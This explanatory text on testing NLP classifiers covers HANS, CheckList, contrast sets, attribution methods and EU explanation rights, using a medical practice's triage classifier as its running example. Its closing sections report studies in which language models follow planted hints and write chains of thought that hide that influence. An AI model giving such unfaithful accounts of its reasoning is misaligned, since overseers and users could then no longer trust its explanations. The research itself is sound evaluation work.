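One shortcut in inference is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words. This is usually right in the MultiNLI training set, where McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen counted 2,158 examples that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. They built a test, HANS, in which this rule and two narrower versions of it are right only half the time.

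For each rule, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, for a total of 30,000. When an example depended on how a verb works, they chose verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the training set in each relevant construction, so that unfamiliar grammar would not cause failures.

They tested four models, including Google's language model BERT. Developers adapt BERT to a particular task by training it further, which is called fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, BERT had an accuracy of 0.84 on that data set's own test. Its results on HANS, where guessing would give 0.50, were as follows.

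| Rule | Example where the rule fails | Accuracy where the rule is right | Accuracy where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The premise contains all the words of the hypothesis | "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors" | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| The hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The senator near the lawyer danced" does not entail "The lawyer danced" | 0.99 | 0.04 |
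| The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" does not entail "The actor slept" | 0.98 | 0.16 |

A model that guessed at random would score about 0.50 in both columns. BERT scored close to 1 in one column and close to 0 in the other, as we would expect from a model that follows the shortcut rules. When the subject and object changed places, as with the doctors and the lawyer, it got none of the examples right. The demonstration system that inferred "Mary killed John" from "John killed Mary" made the same mistake.

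HANS is somewhat difficult for people too. Crowd workers averaged 76%, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded the 105 of 200 who failed simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well where the shortcut rules give the right answer (75%) and where they give the wrong one (77%), so their mistakes probably didn't come from following those rules.

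A similar test for the urgent-message classifier would need urgent messages without "as soon as possible" and routine messages that contain it.

### Why models with equal scores can differ

To test whether BERT's failure on HANS was bad luck in a single training run, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final classifier. Accuracy on the MultiNLI development set stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on sentences with subject and object swapped ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

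A short calculation shows how this can happen. If a share c of the test examples contradicts a shortcut, then:

Accuracy = (1 − c) × accuracy where the shortcut works + c × accuracy where it fails

The 261 examples that contradict the word-overlap rule make up about 0.07% of the 392,702 in the MultiNLI training set. If the development set has the same share, only six or seven of its 9,815 examples contradict the rule. A model that gets all of them wrong loses less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

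The training set also gives little reason to prefer a model that handles word order over one that doesn't. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different sets of weights fit the training data about equally well, and that the random starting point and the order of examples determine which set a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later support from Juneja and colleagues, who found that the runs that generalised well and those that relied on word overlap lay in separate basins, or low regions, of the loss. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification, meaning that the data and the training procedure do not determine which of several equally accurate models comes out.

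Developers cannot solve this by choosing the run with the best score. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 runs of fine-tuning the smaller version of BERT on a paraphrase task. The 15% of runs that did best on one set of held-out examples were only 0.09 points better than average on another, so their lead was almost entirely due to chance. Runs of the larger version differed more in their underlying accuracy, with an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version. But even a run that really is more accurate on ordinary examples may not be more accurate on rare ones.

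If a supplier retrains the urgent-message classifier, the new version could therefore have the same precision and recall as the old one but fail on messages the old one handled. The practice has to test the exact version it intends to use. The supplier can also train several versions and compare them on cases where likely shortcuts fail, but almost nobody could afford to train several versions of a large language model.

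### Building a behavioural test suite

HANS examines one family of shortcuts in detail, but a deployer usually has many possible weaknesses to check. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted a method from software engineering for this purpose and called it CheckList. It consists of behavioural tests, each of which is a set of inputs that checks one stated ability. Testers judge only the model's outputs, so CheckList also works on models they can reach only through an API.

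Testers first list the abilities the task requires. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten to start from, including vocabulary, negation, the order of events, names, typos, fairness, and who did what to whom. The medical practice might add the ability to tell a patient's current symptoms from those in their family history.

For each ability, testers then try to write three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer. A directional test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Here are two of each for the urgent-message classifier:

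| Type | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "{My husband} has had {slurred speech} since {this morning}." | Urgent |
| Minimum functionality | "Please send me a copy of my {vaccination record} as soon as possible." | Not urgent |
| Invariance | Change the patient's name in a real message | Same label |
| Invariance | Add "Sorry to bother you with this" to a real message | Same label |
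| Directional | Add "My lips have started to turn blue" to a real message | Probability of "urgent" does not fall |
| Directional | Add "The hospital checked this yesterday and found nothing wrong" to a real message | Probability of "urgent" does not rise |

The words in braces are slots. With 4 relatives, 12 symptoms and 10 times, the first template produces 4 × 12 × 10 = 480 messages. If the classifier misses 80 of these messages, its failure rate (wrong outputs divided by total cases) is 80/480, or about 17%.

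Testers should also break the failures down by slot. Each symptom appears in 40 messages, and all 80 misses might involve either slurred speech or a drooping face. The classifier would then handle ten symptoms correctly and miss every message about the other two, both of which are signs of a stroke. Because the test covers only 12 symptoms, testers should not treat the 480 filled templates as 480 independent pieces of evidence about this ability.

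Invariance and directional tests compare the model's outputs before and after an edit to the input, so the practice can run them on real messages that nobody has labelled. Almost any edit shifts a model's probabilities slightly, so Ribeiro and colleagues counted an invariance failure only if the predicted label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1.

They tried CheckList on commercial systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that judge whether a text is favourable. These are some of the failure rates from November 2019:

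| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" should not count as negative | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" should not count as negative | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |
| Changing a place name should not change the verdict | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Adding a random web address or username should not change the verdict | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |

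Such problems can go unnoticed on ordinary test data even when the data include the relevant cases. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, after fine-tuning on film reviews. On held-out reviews containing negation, the two models were 91.5% and 93.9% accurate. Yet they failed 74.0% and 30.2% of the tests that put a neutral phrase between the negation and the word it applied to, as in "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." In real reviews, other words presumably often indicate the verdict.

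Templates can also isolate a shortcut based on a stereotype. A BERT model that answers questions about a passage was given sentences like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked "Who is a doctor?" It wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time when the woman was the doctor, but wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time when the man was.

### Whether testers find more faults this way

Ribeiro and colleagues took CheckList to the Microsoft team responsible for one of these commercial systems. The team already used public benchmarks and had built its own tests, including some for negation. In a session of about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 new tests. They had time to run about 20, and these revealed many faults they had not known about.

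A more controlled study had 18 participants test a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Each had two hours, including instructions. One third received no further guidance, one third received the list of abilities, and the rest received both the list and the template tools. The averages per person were:

| | No guidance | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
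| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Faults worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list accounted for most of the increase in faults found. Templates multiplied the number of examples by about 40, but participants who had them found less than one extra fault on average. With six people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. Participants rated the severity of their own findings, but a new person who rated them again reached nearly identical totals. For a practice with little time, an afternoon with a nurse listing what the classifier must be able to do is probably more useful than a tool that generates thousands of messages.

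### Using a language model to look for failures

People still have to think of the tests. *SYNTHEVAL* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) uses a large language model for part of this work and applies the method to judging film reviews.

1. The language model LLaMA 2 generated 100,000 sentences, each starting from a few words taken from real reviews.
2. LLaMA 2 and the classifier under test both labelled every sentence. Software ranked the sentences by how far the two models' probabilities differed and kept the top 10,000.
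3. People read through these for patterns, turned the patterns into templates with known answers, and measured the classifier's accuracy on each.

One of the classifiers, a large version of RoBERTa fine-tuned on 15 data sets, had an accuracy of 92.4% on a standard test. Its accuracy was only 10.17% on sentences like "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong", with various nouns, adjectives and ways of taking back the opinion. Accuracy varied with the wording. It was 22.5% for a template with the fixed ending "But I was wrong" (3,731 errors in 4,814 sentences) and 0.56% when the retraction came before the opinion. Guessing between the two labels would give 50%, so the classifier was evidently responding to words like "awful" and ignoring the retraction.

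Results were better for the opposite cases, in which the writer takes back a favourable opinion, though 57.29% is still poor. Zhao and colleagues suggest that film critics revise their opinions downwards more often than upwards, so the training data would contain more examples of that. A smaller classifier, 91.0% accurate on the standard test, wrongly classified every sentence of the form "I was blown away by this book" as negative.

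This method finds sentences on which LLaMA 2 and the classifier disagree. If both models rely on the same shortcut, they will give the same wrong answer, and the people looking for patterns will not see the sentence.

### Contrast sets

Another approach is to have an expert edit real test items, changing each as little as possible while making a different answer correct. Researchers call the original and its edited versions a contrast set. For example, a nurse might take the urgent message "I have had chest pain since this morning and it is getting worse" and change it to "I had chest pain last spring and it has not come back", which is routine. A classifier that marks every mention of chest pain as urgent will get the second one wrong.

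The most useful score is consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every version right. Suppose the classifier is right on 90 of 100 original messages and on 70 of their edited versions. Its consistency is between 60% and 70%, depending on how many of the mistakes fall in the same pairs. Its average accuracy is 80%, which overstates how often it can tell an urgent message from a very similar routine one.

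The nurse can make these edits without a theory about which shortcut the model uses, which building HANS required. The edited messages also stay close to what patients write. The main drawback is that someone who understands the task has to edit each message by hand, and a colleague should check the new label. The edits can also introduce a new clue, for example if the nurse always makes a message routine by adding "last spring".

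### Shortcuts in large language models

The classifiers in these experiments are old. A current large language model would probably pass most of the tests in the tables above, so the older classifiers' failure rates should not count as evidence against it. But Zhao and colleagues point out that industry still relies on smaller models because they are cheaper to run, and the supplier's classifier could well be one of them.

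The same procedures apply to large language models, with some changes. These models can give different answers to the same message, so testers should first send some messages twice unedited, as Gourabathina and colleagues did in what were effectively invariance tests. If 5% of labels change without an edit, and 12% change after an edit that should make no difference, the edit accounts for about 7 percentage points.

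A model may also use memory as a shortcut. GPT-5.2, for example, solved a programming problem by recalling the software's release notes. Testers can check for this by changing a detail, such as the numbers in a maths problem, so that the remembered answer is wrong.

A model might also use a sentence pattern as a cue for the topic. If nearly all questions of the form "Where is X located?" in its training data concern geography, the model could link the pattern itself with geography and give too little weight to the words in it. To test for this, the tester can fill the pattern with nonsense words and see whether the model still confidently names a place, which would be a bad sign. The tester can also change the pattern but keep the meaning, as in "Tell me which country Paris is in", and check that the answer stays the same. Patients often describe symptoms in the pattern "I have had X for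 Y", so the medical practice should check that its classifier treats "I have had this phone number for ten years" as routine.

### Limits of behavioural tests

Testers can only find what they think to look for. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, point out that the CheckList suite for film reviews and similar texts tests whether the verdict stays the same when a person's name is changed, but has no such test for the names of organisations. HateCheck covers only seven of the many groups that hate speech targets, even though its developers interviewed 21 people who work on online hate for non-governmental organisations. Ribeiro and colleagues allowed for this limit when the commercial systems passed simple fairness tests, concluding only that the systems were "not unfair enough to fail" them.

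Test sentences made from templates are often unnatural. Few people would write "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No.", so a failure on it may not matter much. A model can also fail a test because its training data didn't cover what the test measures. BERT failed 94.6% of the tests with neutral sentences, but the film reviews it was trained on were labelled only positive or negative.

A failure rate also does not measure how often the problem will come up. Suppose the practice's inbox holds 10,000 messages, of which 200 are urgent and perhaps two mention a drooping face. A classifier that misses both loses one percentage point of recall, although each of those patients may be having a stroke. The practice has to combine the failure rate with estimates of how common such messages are and how much harm a miss would do.

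When a model fails a test, an obvious response is to train it on more examples like those in the test. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tried this with HANS. They added 30,000 new examples from the same templates to the MultiNLI training set, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to almost 100%. They then left some templates out of the training data to see whether the improvement carried over, and the results were mixed. BERT scored 0% on passive sentences that entailed the hypothesis, probably because none of the passive sentences in the added examples did. On comparative sentences from another researcher's test, accuracy in cases where word overlap is misleading rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

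Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HATECHECK*, ran a similar experiment with hate speech. HateCheck's 3,728 cases test 29 abilities, grouped into 11 classes such as negation and spelling variations. Fine-tuning BERT on part of the suite improved its results on individual abilities withheld from training. When the researchers withheld a whole class, BERT's results on that class did not change significantly, so it had mostly learned to handle tests closely related to those it trained on. Fine-tuning also lowered its scores on ordinary tweets.

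In one tweet, a user asked for a scholarship and put spaces between the letters in the first part of the message. The model gave the correct label, "not hateful", a probability of 98% before the extra training on HateCheck and only 1% afterwards. Every HateCheck example with spaced-out letters is hateful, because the makers wanted to test whether people could hide hate speech this way. From these examples, the model had learned a new shortcut, which was to treat spaced-out letters as a sign of hate speech.

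Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) extended the experiment to the CheckList suites. They further trained a BERT model for film reviews on the suite alone, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 91.7% to 82.3%. They then scored the model by the harmonic mean of this accuracy and the share of suite tests it passed. The score rose from 72.9 to 90.3, which is possible with the lower accuracy only if the model passed practically every test. The score was 81.0 when they withheld whole classes of abilities from the training, and it fell to 66.0, lower than before the extra training, when they withheld a whole type of test, such as all the invariance tests.

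The effect was far worse on a model that answers questions about a passage: the share of its answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. Training on a mixture of ordinary and suite examples avoided this drop, with 85.5% exact matches and 91.3% accuracy on film reviews, but it did not reliably improve results on withheld classes.

The practice will want to tell its supplier about failed tests, and the supplier may use them for training. If it does, new messages from the same templates would show little about whether the classifier has improved. The practice should keep all its tests for some abilities to itself and run them on each new version.

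## Explaining a single answer and checking the explanation

Behavioural tests can show which kinds of message the practice's classifier handles badly, but not why it marked a particular patient's message as routine. The people who might ask for that explanation need different things from it. The supplier's engineer wants to fix the fault, so she needs to know what in the message produced the output. A nurse has to decide whether to rely on the label, so an explanation is useful to her only if it looks different when the classifier is wrong. The patient wants reasons that he can understand and dispute.

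In the European Union, some people have a legal right to the reasons for an automated decision about them. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer in Austria whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract worth about €10 a month, because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles her to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It said a complex formula is not enough, but suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrets must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much to disclose.

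Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a decision seriously affects a person and is based on a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, though some listed systems are exempt. The list includes credit scoring and emergency patient triage, so the practice's classifier might fall under it. The Act's original starting date was 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the main duties for these systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but relies on the same definition of a high-risk system, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

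Neither law prescribes a technical method. But the court's ruling refers to principles "actually applied", so a convincing but inaccurate explanation of what the system did would not satisfy the ruling.

### Scoring the words of an input

For text, a feature attribution usually has one number per word. Suppose a model scores how favourable a text is, with positive scores for praise, and that it gives these scores to the phrase "not bad" and its parts:

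| Words the model receives | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| "not" | −0.2 |
| "bad" | −1.0 |
| "not bad" | 0.4 |

The simplest method is deletion. We remove one word, run the model again and see how far the score drops:

Attribution of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Deleting "bad" lowers the score from 0.4 to −0.2, so "bad" gets 0.4 − (−0.2) = +0.6. Deleting "not" lowers it to −1.0, so "not" gets 0.4 − (−1.0) = +1.4. By this measure, both words made the verdict more favourable. The two numbers add up to 2.0, although the phrase scores only 0.4, because each includes the whole benefit of combining the two words.

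Deletion can also miss words that matter. If a review contains both "excellent" and "wonderful", and either one is enough for a favourable verdict, removing only one doesn't change the verdict, so both words get a score of zero. In *Model-Agnostic Explanations and Evaluation of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro (2018) tested how often this kind of problem arises. He trained simple decision trees on book and DVD reviews, so that he knew which words each prediction used. Removing one word at a time identified only 37% of these words for the books and 48% for the DVDs.

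Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid both problems by averaging over many starting points. We start with no words, add them one at a time in some order, and record how much the score changes when each word arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For a text of n words, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ over all sets S without word i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

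Here |S| is the number of words in the set, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those words come before word i. "Not bad" has only two orders. If "bad" comes first, it changes the score from 0 to −1.0. If "not" comes first, "bad" changes the score from −0.2 to 0.4, a change of +0.6. The average of −1.0 and +0.6 is −0.2, so "bad" now has a negative attribution. "Not" gets the average of −0.2 and +1.4, which is +0.6. The two attributions add up to 0.4, the score of the phrase.

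Deletion and Shapley values therefore give opposite answers about whether "bad" raised or lowered the score, and both are correct. Deletion measures how the score would change if someone cut the word from this exact phrase. Shapley values divide the total score among the words, and they count the cases in which "bad" appears without "not". An engineer who wants to predict the effect of an edit should use deletion. Shapley values are for splitting up the whole score, and the −0.2 does not mean that removing "bad" would raise it. Computing exact Shapley values also requires scoring every subset of the words. A 20-word message has 2^20, or about a million, subsets, so in practice software tries a sample of them.

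Ribeiro's own method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. It works like this:

1. Software makes thousands of copies of the text, each with a random selection of words removed.
2. The model scores every copy.
3. Each copy z gets a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
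4. The software finds the weighted sum of words, g, that best matches the model's scores, by minimising Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))². A limit on the number of words in g, such as ten, keeps the explanation readable.

For the decision trees, LIME recovered 97% of the important words for the books and 98% for the DVDs. But its attributions depend on how it weights the versions of the text, a setting that the reader of the explanation will probably never see. In "not bad", the weights can change the sign of the attribution for "bad". If all four versions of the phrase count equally and g includes a constant, LIME gives "bad" −0.2, the same as the word's Shapley value. If each missing word halves a version's weight, the attribution becomes about +0.07. If each missing word cuts the weight to a tenth, it becomes +0.45, which is closer to the result from deletion.

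A weighted sum also cannot represent how "not" reverses "bad". If every version of the phrase is weighted equally, the best fit is off by 0.4 on each one, an error as large as the score being explained. Ribeiro acknowledges that LIME may be unable to produce a faithful explanation when the model is this non-linear near the input, and he suggests showing users how well the simple model fits.

Integrated gradients need access to the network's weights, so they don't work through an ordinary API. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It starts from a neutral baseline input x′, such as a text of blank tokens, and moves gradually from there to the real input x. At each point along the way, calculus gives the slope of the output with respect to each number in the input, and the method averages these slopes:

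Attribution of i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Each word enters the network as a vector, so the software adds up the attributions for the numbers in that vector to get a single attribution for the word.

To apply this to "not bad", let n and b stand for "not" and "bad", each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The formula f = −0.2n − b + 1.6nb reproduces all four scores. The slope for b is −1 + 1.6n. As n and b rise together from the baseline to the full phrase, this slope goes from −1.0 to +0.6 and averages −0.2. Integrated gradients therefore give "bad" the same value as Shapley values do, while the slope at the full phrase gives the same value as deletion. In a real network, the scores between baseline and input don't follow such a simple formula, and a different baseline can change the result.

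| Method | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | +1.4 | +0.6 |
| Shapley values | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| LIME, equal weights | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| LIME, weight halved for each missing word | +0.87 | +0.07 |
| Integrated gradients, with the formula above | +0.6 | −0.2 |

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

All five rows look like reasonable explanations, so we can't tell which one to trust from how they look. Jacovi and Goldberg made this point in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which separated faithfulness to the model's process from plausibility to people. They advised against asking people whether an explanation is faithful, because people can't see that process and will judge whether the explanation sounds sensible. If a classifier flags a message because of the phrase "as soon as possible", an explanation that highlights "chest pain" will seem right to the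 nurse but mislead the engineer. They also argued for measuring degrees of faithfulness, since every explanation simplifies and none will be perfectly faithful. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats utility as a separate quality, meaning whether an explanation helps someone achieve a goal, such as making a better decision.

A common pair of tests for faithfulness comes from *ERASER* (DeYoung and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for explanations that highlight words:

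Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the highlighted words)

Sufficiency = f(x) − f(the highlighted words alone)

Here f is the probability of the label that the model chose. Suppose the classifier gives "I have had chest pain since this morning and it is getting worse" a 0.95 probability of being urgent, and an explanation highlights "chest pain". If the probability drops to 0.30 without these words, comprehensiveness is 0.65. If the probability is 0.90 with only these words, sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and sufficiency near zero, because the model relied mainly on the highlighted words.

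Both tests feed the model text that nobody would write. "I have had since this morning and it is getting worse" is not an English sentence, and the classifier's training data contained few inputs like it. The probability may drop because the message no longer mentions chest pain, or because the model handles broken sentences erratically. Deletion, LIME and Shapley values have the same problem, because they also run the model on fragments. The tests also tend to favour explanations that come from deleting words, because those explanations and the tests measure nearly the same thing.

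Researchers can replace words instead of removing them. A later method by Ribeiro uses similar words of the same grammatical type, which keeps the text readable. But if the software replaces "chest pain" with "back pain", the result measures the difference between the two symptoms rather than the effect of mentioning chest pain. Researchers can also train the model on texts with missing words so that gaps are no longer unusual input, but the explanation then applies to the retrained model rather than the original.

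These tests can still reveal a problem when they compare explanations under the same conditions. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, used them to study what happens when a model explains its answer in a different language from the input. This is common, for example when customers write in Hindi and the support team reads English. The models had to give a label, quote the supporting words from the input in their original language, and write a short explanation in either that language or English.

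Banerjee and colleagues counted labels instead of measuring probabilities. Their comprehensiveness is the share of cases in which the label changes after the quoted words are hidden, and their sufficiency is the share in which the quoted words alone produce the same label, so higher is better for both. For Hindi inputs on an inference task, the model Qwen2.5-7B had these results:

| | Explanation in Hindi | Explanation in English |
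|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.811 | 0.806 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.719 | 0.461 |
| Sufficiency | 0.253 | 0.387 |
| Overlap with the words people chose | 0.417 | 0.467 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so the model seems to have handled the Hindi equally well in both cases. But when its explanation was in English, it more often quoted words that its label didn't depend on. In one example, the premise says that it was raining and a woman took an umbrella. The model quoted both facts in its Hindi explanation, and hiding them changed its label. In its English explanation it quoted only the rain, and hiding that left the label unchanged.

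Shorter quotations would lower comprehensiveness by themselves, since hiding fewer words changes fewer labels. But they should usually lower sufficiency too, and here it rose, so length is unlikely to be the whole reason. Comprehensiveness fell in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, and 19 of the drops were statistically significant. The drops varied a lot in size. On the same Hindi task, comprehensiveness for the other model, Llama3.1-8B, fell only from 0.678 to 0.604. Both models are small, and the inputs were machine translations of English text, so the figures may not apply to a large current model reading messages originally written in Hindi.

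In the Hindi example, overlap with human choices rose even as comprehensiveness fell. Banerjee and colleagues also found that people tended to rate explanations with more overlap as more convincing, so an English-speaking auditor could prefer the less faithful explanation. The researchers recommend checking faithfulness in the language of the input and treating the English text as a summary.

### The dispute over attention weights

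Attention weights offer one possible explanation of a model's answer. In a layer with attention, the network updates its vector for each word by taking a weighted average of the vectors for other words. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they are easy to display as a measure of how much each word mattered, but they may not measure this accurately.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued against treating attention weights as explanations. The attention weights in their models correlated only weakly with attributions from deletion and from gradients. They also found very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. If a model makes the same prediction whether its attention is on "awful" or on "the", highlighting "awful" doesn't establish that the word was responsible.

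Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights for one input at a time while keeping the rest of the network fixed, so the altered weights did not come from a trained model. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention weights. This was harder, and the resulting weights were less useful to a simpler model than the original ones. The paper also showed that on some tasks a model with equal weights on every word did about as well as one with learned weights, so those tasks couldn't show much about whether attention explains predictions. They argued that attention can provide an explanation, though other explanations may be equally valid.

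Both sides have a point, because they require different things of an explanation. Jain and Wallace's result is evidence against the claim that attention weights are the only reason for an output, while Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply shows that the weights can still contain information about that output. Serrano and Smith's *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) found that researchers often had to remove a large share of the highest attention weights before the model's decision changed, so showing only the top few words is a risky way to summarize the decision.

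All of these experiments used small models with a single attention layer. A large language model might have 32 layers with 32 sets of attention weights in each, or 1,024 sets in total. By the later layers, the vector at the position of "bad" also contains information from "not" and every other word it has been averaged with, so a high weight on that position doesn't necessarily mean that the word "bad" mattered. A deployer should treat an attention display as a hint and test it by editing the text. (Researchers who study a model's internal parts use attention in more careful ways.)

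### What attributions cannot establish

Better software can't fully resolve these disagreements, because part of the problem is mathematical. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some popular methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near an input. The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. It is linear if, whenever a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a fairly rich class of functions, such as neural networks.

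Suppose that two models each take a single number as input, and both output 0 at our baseline of 0 and 1 at our actual input of 1. A complete method has to give the input an attribution of 1 in both cases. But the first model's output might rise steadily and still be rising when the input reaches 1, while the second's climbs to 1.5 at an input of 0.9 and is falling by the time the input reaches 1. Increasing the input slightly would then raise the first model's output and lower the second's, but nobody could tell from the attribution which model they have.

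The theorem establishes what can happen within the class of possible models, but not how often attributions mislead people about the models that developers actually train. If we know that a model is a plain weighted sum, the attributions determine its behaviour completely. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that are not complete, such as deletion, whose attributions for "not bad" added up to 2.0 instead of 0.4. Those methods have the other weaknesses described above.

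Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what one wants to know, then testing it directly by running the model on suitable inputs. If the practice wants to know whether the classifier would still have flagged a message without "as soon as possible", it can remove the phrase, tidy up the sentence and run the classifier on the edited message. This takes one run of the model and shows how different data would have changed the result, which is the kind of explanation the EU court had in mind. The drawback is that somebody has to think of the right edit, though an attribution can suggest which words to try.

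### Reasons that the model writes itself

A large language model can also explain its answer in words. Many models write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before answering. Training doesn't guarantee that this text is a record of how the model reached its answer, even though it looks like one.

Turpin and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they gave GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude several worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions and wrote reasoning that justified it. In another experiment, the prompt suggested a wrong answer. Such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations that supported the cued answer, only one mentioned the cue.

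Developers have since trained reasoning models to write long chains of thought, and these models seem to explain their answers more faithfully. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mention cues significantly more often than other models do. But Chen and colleagues found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that reasoning models still left out most cues. When one of six kinds of hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so a long explanation is not necessarily faithful.

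Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that somebody had obtained the answer key without permission. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. In 10,276 such cases, a judge model classified whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint as a reason.

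The average acknowledgement rate was 69.7%, but it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was 79.4% for the stolen answer key, 53.9% for the professor and 35.5% for the earlier conversation. The number of active weights explained very little of the difference between models.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young lists several possible reasons, including blunter hints, updates to the model and a more lenient judge. It is also uncertain which answers the hints changed. The study compared each hinted answer with a single unhinted one, and a model that rated two options about equally likely might have switched for some other reason, in which case an explanation that left out the hint would be accurate.

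The choice of judge alone makes a large difference to measured faithfulness. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three automatic judges on the same 10,276 cases. A search for set phrases found 74.4% of them faithful. Adding a panel of three language models for the cases with no match raised this to 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 alone gave 69.7%. For the professor hint, the search with the panel gave 97.3% and Claude 53.9%, mostly because the search with the panel counted any mention of the professor, while Claude required the reasoning to depend on the professor's opinion. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first among the 12 models under one of these two judges and seventh under the other. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) also found that metrics for the faithfulness of written explanations can disagree substantially.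 A supplier's claim that its model's reasoning is "90% faithful" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints were used and what instructions the judge was given.

What a deployer can learn about a hint's influence also depends on whether they see the chain of thought or only the final answer. Young searched each for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it, but they may simply have kept their final answers short because the prompt asked them to select one answer. Either way, a nurse who sees only the final answer would usually find no mention of the hint.

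Hint experiments check for one known influence at a time. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, took a broader approach, based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will handle similar inputs. Suppose a model predicts heart disease for a patient and explains that the patient's age was decisive. An observer who reads this should be better able to guess what the model will predict for a younger patient with the same symptoms. They measured the improvement as a share of what was possible:

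Normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer predicts 80% of the model's answers without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%.

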